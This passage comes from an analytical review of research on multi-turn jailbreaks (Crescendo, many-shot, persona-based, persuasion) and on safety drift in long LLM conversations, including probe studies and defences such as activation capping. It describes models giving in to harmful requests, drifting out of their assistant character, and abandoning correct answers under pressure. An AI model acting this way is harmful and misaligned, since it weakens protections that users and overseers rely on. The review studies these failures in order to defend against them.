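The results give more support to an effect of framing, but they favour the user's framing over one the model shares. Removing the invented role made the attack on Llama-3-8B considerably less effective. But most of the change in the model's refusal direction came at the first turn, when it had had little or no chance to adopt the user's description. Combined messages give it no such chance either. Entrainment could still explain part of the further effect of accumulated history, but none of these studies measured whether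 adopting the user's words made a model more likely to comply. If the tutor resembles these models, the pupil calling the essay "the sample" probably mattered more than the tutor using the word in reply.

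## Evidence from inside the models

Jailbreak studies judge a conversation by its final reply. Researchers with a model's weights can also record its activations during the conversation, and these may change before any reply does. If a framing leads the model to process a harmful request like a harmless one, some trace of that should appear in the activations.

### Probes and projections

At each layer, a model turns every token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers can record these lists for texts they already know to be harmful or harmless, and look for a pattern across the numbers that separates the two groups, since no single number indicates harm.

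The simplest pattern is a direction, the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The projection of a new text's activations $h$ onto this direction, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, measures how far the text lies along it. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful texts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction would be (2, 0). A new text at (2.5, 7) would have a projection of 2.5, closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1, and the 7 would make no difference. A probe is a classifier trained on the same labelled lists. It can be a small neural network, which can also learn boundaries that aren't straight.

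Either method can pick up the wrong pattern. If the harmful examples happened to be shorter, a probe might learn to detect short texts. A reading also shows only that a pattern accompanies a reply. To find out whether the pattern helps cause the reply, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the reply changes.

### The same reply with more history

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, examined how Crescendo affects the ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model and a version with "circuit breakers", extra training meant to derail the model's activations when it begins to produce harmful content. In their developers' tests, circuit breakers held unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. But Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts on the model with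 circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% on the ordinary model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran five Crescendo conversations by hand, each ending in a harmful reply from the hardened model. They trained probes on the replies from 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single exchanges, and the probes classified more than 99% of the held-out tokens correctly. Tokens from the same reply seem to have been in both the training and test sets, which would inflate this figure. They then kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model received with it, so any change in the probes' readings had to come from the context.

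The probes tended to classify a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful when the input included more of the earlier exchanges. In four of the five conversations, the share fell sharply as soon as one earlier exchange was added. Replacing the whole conversation with a blunt statement of the request raised the share considerably. The researchers suggest that the model's activations stay in a region associated with harmless text because no message in the conversation is explicitly harmful. On this account, by the end of the conversation the model has the context it needs to write the harmful reply but still represents that reply as harmless.

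The sharp early fall looks more like the effect of a change in context than a gradual weakening. Li and colleagues similarly found that most of the drop along the refusal direction came at the first turn. One earlier exchange may be enough to establish what the last message refers to and why the user is asking.

But part of the fall may be unrelated to harm. The probes were trained on single exchanges, so each added exchange made the input less like their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalise to long ones. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), probes passed a standard test partly by tracking the position in the conversation and how much text the model had just read. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test harmless exchanges of the same length, which would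 have shown how much of the fall came from extra text alone. They acknowledge that their probes may have detected something other than harmfulness.

### Whether it matters who wrote the earlier replies

Two other tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues bear directly on entrainment. In one, they put the entire history into a single user message, which removed the markers identifying the assistant's replies. The probe readings were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. In the other, they kept the conversation but prevented the final reply from drawing on the assistant's earlier replies. This shifted the probe readings for the final reply toward "harmful" in some conversations and changed them much less in others.

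The first result, like the success of the combined messages in *M2S*, is hard to explain by either partner-specific entrainment or consistency with one's own words. The reading hardly changed even though nothing in the single message was marked as the assistant's.

The second result shows that the earlier replies sometimes contributed. But hiding a reply removes both its content and the information that the model wrote it, and the first test suggests that the effect came from the content. In the tutoring case, what the tutor wrote about "the sample" could affect its next reply, but it would make little difference who had written it.

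A weak point in this argument is that old replies may still sound like an assistant after their markers are gone. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to detect which role a model assigns to text. They put identical web text inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only how the markers affect the activations. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as output from a software tool. In four models, the probes still gave the messages an average probability of 76 to 88% of being the user's, which shows that style affected the assigned role more than the label did.

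If Llama-3-8B works the same way, the single-message test removed the assistant's label but left text that still seemed to be in the assistant's voice. The test would then be fairly strong evidence that the markers don't matter, but weaker evidence that it doesn't matter who is speaking. The evidence for both conclusions is also limited to five successful, hand-made conversations and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model.

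Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, kept the assistant's marker and varied the source of the assistant's words. They fitted a direction in the models' representations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then followed it through conversations in which the assistant made strange claims. After a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, the separation had reversed for questions on that subject, so the model represented false answers as factual. Its accuracy on those questions also fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

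Gemma hadn't written the chakra conversation. In a separate comparison, a borrowed conversation about machine consciousness had much the same effect as one in which Gemma wrote the assistant's side. So a model doesn't need to have written the earlier replies, as long as they appear under its marker. But the marker isn't enough by itself. The readings changed much less when the assistant's earlier reply was a science-fiction story containing similar claims. In one transcript where the model argued both sides of a debate, the readings flipped back and forth with the side it was taking.

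These results suggest that the internal change depends on the position the assistant takes in the conversation. A tutor that says "sample" while refusing has not taken the pupil's position, so there is no reason to expect the same change. However, the direction measured factuality, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a framing that makes a request look permissible.

### Recognising harm and refusing

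*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, a later study by Yelyzaveta Husieva and Lauren Alvarez, seems at first to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues. It used three automated attacks on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation has a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Removing the history or merging it into one user message generally lowered this figure.

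Both findings can be right because the studies used different data and measured activations at different points. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on isolated exchanges and measured activations in the model's final reply. Husieva and Alvarez measured them at the end of the user's message, and their best direction came from the last turns of complete conversations. During a long attack, the activations could move away from both those of a blunt harmful request and those of an innocent chat. Husieva and Alvarez also suggest a simpler explanation, that the separation grows because the user's later messages are more openly harmful.

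They also derived a second direction, a rough proxy for refusal, by comparing successful and failed attacks. It was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

That leaves two ways a framing could weaken a refusal. It could stop the model from detecting what is being requested, or it could leave detection intact but make the model less likely to refuse when it detects harm. In the second case, the tutor's activations might clearly represent "the rest of the sample" as the assigned essay, even as the tutor writes it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results favour the first possibility, and Husieva and Alvarez's favour the second. Neither study altered the activations to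 test whether the model's behaviour would change as a result.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues altered activations in their study of persona drift. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester or ghost, and without a role. They subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average without a role, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model's activations resemble those of its usual assistant character.

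They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other models playing the user. Each simulated user held 100 conversations with each tested model in each of four domains. All three tested models drifted in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations but only slightly in coding and writing, whichever model played the user.

Fifteen turns may be too few to show persona drift in technical work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models after long sessions as coding agents and found substantial drift in some of them, so coding doesn't reliably keep a model in character.

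Lu and colleagues tested whether leaving the assistant character weakens refusals. They gave Qwen and the other models a role and an unrelated question, recorded the first reply's position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. They used 2,750 combinations of role and first question and paired each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

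A correlation of that size means position accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. The character also matters. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Near the assistant end, harmful replies were very rare.

This supports part of the persona drift explanation, which predicts weaker refusals even on subjects the conversation hasn't covered. The harmful question in this experiment was unrelated to the first question. But the model was explicitly instructed to take on the role, so the experiment doesn't show that a long conversation can push a model out of character, only what can happen once it is.

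**Activation capping.** Lu and colleagues also tested whether keeping a model near the assistant end would make it safer. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum projection $\tau$ and corrects the activations $h$ whenever they fall below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection. If $\tau$ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the minimum is −1.5, so the formula adds $1.5v$ and raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 3, nothing changes. The researchers set $\tau$ near the typical value for ordinary assistant replies and applied the correction in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

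The test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character likely to comply. Without capping, the three original models gave harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a jailbreak. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

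Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence of cause than any correlation. A model's position on the axis, or something close to it, helps determine whether these jailbreaks work. The estimated effect is probably a little high, since Lu and colleagues tried many settings and chose the best using the same kinds of test. A 60% cut from such high rates would also leave roughly a quarter to a third of replies harmful. A persona-based remedy ought to work best against persona-based jailbreaks, and the experiment doesn't show how much capping would help against a user who never mentions a character and keeps asking for the next part of an essay.

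### Whether drift accumulates

Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, which seems to count against slow accumulation. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The summaries explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply.

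Two simple models show why this matters. Let $p_t$ be the position at turn $t$, $u_t$ the user's message and $e_t$ random variation:

$$p_t = f(u_t) + e_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_t = p_{t-1} + g(u_t) + e_t$$

Each message might set the model's position afresh, or it might push the model a little further from wherever it was. If these pushes slowly accumulated, the latest message should predict the change in position better than the position itself. Lu and colleagues found that it predicted the position better than the change.

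The first model also predicts a figure for change about as low as the one observed. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain roughly 27 to 38% of the variation in change, half its share for position, because change also depends on the previous message. But real messages tend to stay on one subject, and if the effects of neighbouring messages had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6, the share would fall to around 10%.

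But the user's messages depend on the conversation, as Lu and colleagues note. Someone who confides in a model and gets a warm reply may confide more next time. The latest message then reflects much of how far the conversation has gone, and could predict the position well even if the drift had built up over many turns. The drift would then build up as the user and the model adjust to each other, which is close to what psycholinguists mean by entrainment, although Lu and colleagues measured character and not shared terms.

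The figures are also harder to interpret because the messages appear to come from all four domains together. A message about a software bug is easy to distinguish from one about grief, and the domains differ greatly in average position, so recognising the domain would explain much of the variation in position but little of the change from one reply to the next. A clearer test would be to send a message from late in a therapy-like conversation to the same model in a new conversation. If the reply landed in the same place on the axis, the earlier turns would have mattered only through their effect on the user.

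One of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggests that drift can be reversed. A jailbreak cast Qwen as an insider-trading broker, and Qwen answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, and the projection returned to the assistant's range. Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. Its unethical replies were still in the transcript, so if consistency with its own words had been the main influence, it should have kept answering harmful questions. However, this is a single conversation, and the harmless replies were more recent than the unethical ones, so consistency with them could also explain the refusals.

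### Many demonstrations and one refusal

The clearest internal evidence of gradual movement comes from many-shot jailbreaks. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful request. They recorded the activations at the request's last token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and plotted them on a map made from harmful and harmless prompts shown on their own.

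With one demonstration, the request fell among the harmful prompts on the map. It moved closer to the harmless ones with each increase in the number of demonstrations, and fell among them with 16. The wording of the request never changed, so the demonstrations must have caused the shift. Because their number doubled each time, even steady progress across the map could mean that each demonstration had less effect than the last.

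Chen and colleagues interpret the movement as temporary fine-tuning, in which processing the demonstrations shifts the activations much as training on them would. In simplified notation, their formula for the shift in the activations for a request $x$ is

$$\text{shift}(x) \approx \eta \cdot \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = -J(x)\,g_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $\eta$ is the training step size. The gradient $g_i$ is the change to the weights that would most worsen the model's prediction of the harmful answer in demonstration $i$, so training moves the weights the opposite way. $J(x)$ describes how the activations for $x$ respond to small changes in the weights. Each $s_i$ is the direction and relative size of the shift in activations that training on one demonstration would cause.

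The formula doesn't explain the result it is meant to. Dividing by $N$ makes the shift an average, so 16 similar demonstrations would move the request no further than one would, unless $\eta$ grows with $N$. The derivation also assumes the equivalence in question, because it starts by defining the new activations as those that a training step would produce. The idea may still be right, and other research on in-context learning supports versions of it. But the Bayesian model also predicts gradual movement as evidence of a compliant assistant builds up, so the map isn't evidence for one over the other.

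As a remedy, Chen and colleagues add one fixed exchange to the input, in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses. Across eight combinations of attack and benchmark, this cut the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 2.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5-7B. It also stopped every Crescendo attack in their tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the exchange added, Llama and Qwen refused harmless requests only slightly more often, and all four models scored about the same on tests of ability. Where the exchange was placed made a very large difference to the attack success rate, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark show.

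| Position of the added refusal | 32 harmful demonstrations | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Among the earlier exchanges | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Some of the baselines are uncertain. Qwen's success rate with 32 demonstrations is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in the test of longer contexts, where it reaches 39.5% only with 256. The improvement is large whichever figure is correct.

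The remedy's success supports the fine-tuning interpretation less than it might seem to. Chen and colleagues argue that the added refusal pulls the request's activations back toward the harmful region. But Llama and Qwen process text from left to right, so an exchange placed after the request can't alter the request's activations, only those at later positions, including the one where the reply begins. The refusal may work simply because it is the most recent example of how the assistant behaves, which would fit Dai and Patel's finding that recent demonstrations have a strong effect.

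*ContextEcho* describes a similar remedy for persona drift. A single exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted after a long coding session, largely restored the models' usual assistant manner. The tutor's first refusal, by contrast, came at the start of the conversation, where adding a refusal helped Llama least.

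## Drift in long conversations without an attack

Jailbreaks and planted demonstrations are specific causes of change in a model's behaviour, but most long conversations contain neither. OpenAI nevertheless warned in August 2025 that safety training can weaken as conversations in general grow longer. Longer conversations contain not only more text but also more requests, more of the user's opinions and more of the model's own replies. The available evidence suggests that a conversation's content matters more than its length, although few of the relevant studies measured refusals.

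### Irrelevant text

The simplest way to study the effect of length is to add text unrelated to the request. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail*, testing four models as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, about the length of a long novel, to harmful tasks from a benchmark covering areas such as fraud and disinformation.

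With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half the starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks regardless of the amount of padding.

Grok's lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous, because it also became unable to complete tasks. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero with 200,000 tokens of padding. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals in other models. A change in the refusal rate at extreme lengths may therefore occur because the model no longer functions properly.

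The padding in these tests also came after the task, so longer padding put the request further from the reply. In a conversation, the newest request comes last. When the researchers put the padding before the task, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost their abilities more slowly.

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) concludes more firmly that length is a main cause of weaker safety, even when the added text is harmless. The results for GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 show that this can't be true of every model and every arrangement of the text.

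Longer inputs can also make models decline more. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions with a false premise. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of them with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% with 128,000. Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% with 512,000. The models corrected the premise less often, partly because they answered fewer questions, but they did not become more likely to go along with it. Safety drift includes correcting less often, so the same replies could count as drift on one measure and as greater caution on another.

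*PrivDrift* (2026) tested whether models would reveal a user's secret after the conversation had moved on to other topics, as real chats often do. The length of the digression made little difference. Its association with leaking was between 0.07 and 0.11 in the three models tested, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The figures cover only fairly short digressions.

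### Persuasion and neutral talk

In the same experiment, the effect of stronger persuasion depended on the model. Under the strongest persuasion, Qwen3-VL-235B leaked more and GPT-OSS-120B leaked less, perhaps because obvious pressure triggered its safety training. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least under moderate persuasion.

If persuasion gradually wears a model down, later turns should be more effective than earlier ones. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) had models try to persuade other models to write essays against the scientific consensus, such as a defence of creationism, in 540 conversations of five turns each. The last column of the table, calculated from the cumulative figures, shows what share of the models that were still refusing complied at that point.

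| Turn | Conversations with an essay so far | Gave way among those still holding out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 26% | 5% |
| 4 and 5 together | About 28% | About 3% |

The risk peaked at the second turn and then fell. This doesn't fit steady erosion, but the easiest cases drop out first, so the later figures come from the most resistant combinations of model and topic. On Holocaust denial, the models wrote almost no essays at any turn. The paper infers that ten or more turns would probably change little where a refusal holds.

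Salmani and Lewis ran much longer conversations, and their results give some reason to doubt this. On the request for medical advice, for example, GPT-OSS-20B's share of safe replies fell by about 9 percentage points per reply up to the sixth reply, and by about 0.4 points per reply from then to the fifty-first. Most of the decline came early here too, but the slower decline afterwards added up. But the simulated user pursued the harmful goal throughout, so the experiment can't show whether fifty replies of small talk would have had any effect.

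The best test of neutral talk comes from Chen (2026), *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, which studied the stance a model takes toward a user who seeks emotional support. It did not measure refusals. At one extreme, the model encourages the user to turn to friends, family or professionals. At the other, it presents itself as the only one who understands.

Chen used instructions and several turns of conversation to establish one of two stances, then replaced the instructions with generic ones and continued both conversations with the same neutral messages. To measure the stance without affecting the original conversation, Chen sent a neutral test message to a copy and then discarded the copy.

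The two stances stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. They reached full strength within about six turns and did not deepen in longer conversations of up to 36 turns. A disturbed stance recovered when Chen deleted the turns that had disturbed it. If those turns stayed in the transcript, further neutral conversation hardly changed the stance, so the disturbance persisted.

This resembles a conceptual pact in that a shared understanding outlasted the instructions that helped create it. Repetition may be important for that. In Chen's tests with short contexts, the effect of a single assertion on a model's apparent beliefs faded by about 80% per turn. By analogy, a pupil might need to say "the sample" repeatedly to have a lasting effect on how the tutor treats everything that follows.

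The analogy has limits. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the experiment didn't vary the partner's identity. Human raters agreed well about extreme replies but hardly at all about those in the middle, so only the large differences are reliable. In Chen's separate safety benchmark, adding a person with conflicting wishes lowered one model's pass rate from 91% to 86% and another's from 100% to 99%, but neither change was statistically significant. The benchmark apparently didn't use the conversations that had established a stance, so it is unknown whether a model in the more possessive state also refuses less.

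### Drift that levels off

*Drift No More?* argues that drift settles at a level instead of growing without limit, which fits a stance that stops deepening after six turns. The study measured drift as the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. In one task, a model had to keep to three bullet points in a formal tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard.

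Let $D_t$ be the drift at turn $t$. The researchers fitted a line relating each change in drift to its current level:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, high drift tends to fall and low drift tends to rise. Drift should settle at $D_t = -a/b$, where the average change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B in the writing task, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so drift should settle at about 20.4.

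The researchers interpret the negative slope as a force pulling the model back toward its usual level, but a slope of −1 would appear even without such a force. Setting $b = -1$ turns the equation into $D_{t+1} = a + \text{noise}$, in which the previous turn's drift has no influence. Without reminders, the fitted slopes for the three models were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The first two are almost exactly what independent variation from turn to turn would produce.

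That is still evidence that drift doesn't accumulate, at least over the eight turns of the writing task. It also agrees with the finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the user's latest message. It doesn't show that a model recovers by itself after something has caused it to drift.

Reminding the models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns helped. In the customer task, drift fell by 6 to 12% and an AI judge's ratings rose by 16 to 27%. But in the writing task, the estimated level of drift for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. A tutor might also benefit from having the school's rule repeated.

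However, the study measured how well models kept to a goal, not whether they refused. A model can keep perfectly to a harmful goal, and average probabilities could differ only slightly even when the model's treatment of one particular request changes greatly. Even if refusal rates level off, they may be unacceptably low by then.

### How long correct answers last

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) avoids one problem with averaging over turns by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. The study measured how long a model went before giving its first wrong answer to a quiz question it had initially answered correctly. Nine models received up to eight follow-up messages per question, which challenged the answer with misleading claims, emotional appeals, supposed expert opinion and similar pressure. The data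 covered 36,951 turns.

The central quantity is the hazard $h(t)$, the probability of failing at turn $t$ among conversations that have not failed yet. The probability of surviving through turn $t$ is

$$S(t) = (1-h(1)) \times (1-h(2)) \times \dots \times (1-h(t))$$

Failures accumulate over a long conversation even if the hazard, the chance of failure at each turn, stays constant, just as they do with repeated tries at a refused request. A rising hazard would therefore be better evidence of weakening than a growing total.

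The researchers then tested whether changes in the user's messages predicted failure. They converted each message into a numerical summary of its meaning and measured its distance from the previous one. They called this distance abrupt drift and the running total cumulative drift. Abrupt drift was associated with a much higher risk of failure, and for GPT-4o a one-unit increase multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. Cumulative drift seemed protective, lengthening the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute this to models adapting as the conversation develops.

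A simpler possibility is that longer conversations accumulate more drift because the total can only grow. If the analysis summarised each conversation only up to its failure, the high totals would be a result of survival rather than a cause of it. One of the study's statistical models compares conversations at the same turn, which should largely avoid this problem. But in another part of the results, more drift went with earlier failure. The high-risk group, defined as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, failed after a median of 4.2 turns, compared with more than 7.8 in the low-risk group.

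"Drift" may also be a misleading name for what changed. The follow-ups all put pressure on an answer to the same question, so a large distance between two messages probably often meant a switch from one kind of pressure to another, such as from politeness to an appeal to authority. The results therefore don't show that changing the subject is dangerous, or that gradually shifting a conversation is safe.

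The tests also concern factual consistency. A model that abandons a correct answer and a tutor that abandons a rule may both be giving in to the user, but the tutor has no fact to check its decision against. The tests don't cover conversations longer than eight turns.

### Premises that build up

The pressure in that experiment was overt. A user who sincerely believes something false may keep building on the belief without pressuring the model. Each message then presupposes a little more, and a model that doesn't object helps make the belief common ground.

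In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied this with nine invented users. Each had three 12-turn conversations with a model. The model received periodic prompts intended to keep it grounded in one conversation, a single safety instruction in another, and no help in the third. AI judges scored each conversation from −1 to 4 by how far the model endorsed the unsupported belief.

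Periodic prompts lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no help. They did not do detectably better than the single instruction (a difference of 0.03 points, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18). If the early instruction had lost most of its effect by the later turns, the periodic prompts should have had a clear advantage. Twelve turns may be too few for the instruction to weaken that much.

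The pilot had only nine users, and the judges may have been able to tell which conversations had received help. The researchers removed the prompts before scoring, but a test could still identify the condition from the model's style 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. More importantly, each conversation received one overall score, so a model that endorsed the belief in its first reply could score the same as one that came to endorse it gradually. The pilot therefore shows that the endorsements can be reduced, but it doesn't show that they accumulate over a conversation.

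### Two models in conversation

Conversations between models, with no human user, make it easier to see how each side affects the other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models. Copies of the same model started out sounding much like any other pair, but each model's debates gradually moved toward a characteristic style. Ko and Geiping call these end states attractors.

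They measured how much two different models converged as

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between their final turns when paired together}}{\text{distance between their final turns when each is paired with itself}}$$

A score of 0 means no convergence and 1 means complete convergence. The average over 17 pairs was 0.236, so the final turns were 23.6% closer together. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended 1.3% further apart.

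Partners also influenced some models more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way from its own usual end state toward its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too.

Some of this convergence probably occurs because two models in the same debate respond to the same arguments in their final turns. The comparison uses final turns from separate debates, so it doesn't account for this. A random turn from another debate between the same two models would be a better baseline, much like the artificial pairs in the GPT-5 shape game. The models also changed a lot in ways unrelated to their partner's style.

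The most useful result for the question of refusals is that two sides could write more alike without agreeing more. After each turn, the models answered a questionnaire about their position. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften toward neutrality, but Grok's two sides came to write similar text while still holding different positions. This is a counterexample to the idea that adopting a partner's way of talking leads a speaker to adopt the partner's view. The evidence on refusals is indirect, because the instructions told each model which side to take and nobody asked for anything that a model ought to refuse.

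### Evidence from deployed systems

Developers, who see far more long conversations than any outside researcher, have started to treat them as a separate problem. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, for instance, covers multi-turn safety tests separately from single-turn ones, and OpenAI has reported safer replies in long conversations after further training. A product that does worse in long conversations has a fault whatever the cause. But comparing long and short conversations can't by itself identify the cause, because different people have long and short conversations, and for different reasons.

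An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to 5% of messages about work and 20% of messages about personal crises, at every point in a conversation. If 90% of conversations at turn 5 are about work, the overall rate of unsafe replies there is 6.5%. If people with work questions tend to leave sooner, so that only 30% of conversations at turn 50 are about work, the overall rate more than doubles to 15.5%, even though the model's behavior on each topic has not changed.

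Following the same conversations from beginning to end removes this difference between groups. The model's earlier replies still affect what the user writes next, which also complicates the persona drift results.

Observational data can still be good enough to predict failures. Li, Krishnan and Padman turned their survival model into a warning system and tested it on 140 new conversations. In 76% of the conversations that failed, it raised an alarm before the first wrong answer, typically two turns ahead. It also raised false alarms in 19% of the conversations that didn't fail. A developer could respond to such a warning by repeating an instruction or bringing in a human, without knowing why the model was about to fail.

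To find the cause, researchers need to control the conversation's history. Chen's method of copying a conversation at different points and giving each copy the same test message would also work for refusals. In the tutoring case, a researcher could replace the pupil's talk of "the sample" with the same amount of talk about the weather, and end both versions with the same request for the essay. If the tutor refused less as both versions grew longer, length would be the likely cause. If it refused less only in the version about the sample, the cause would be what the pupil and the tutor had said about the work.
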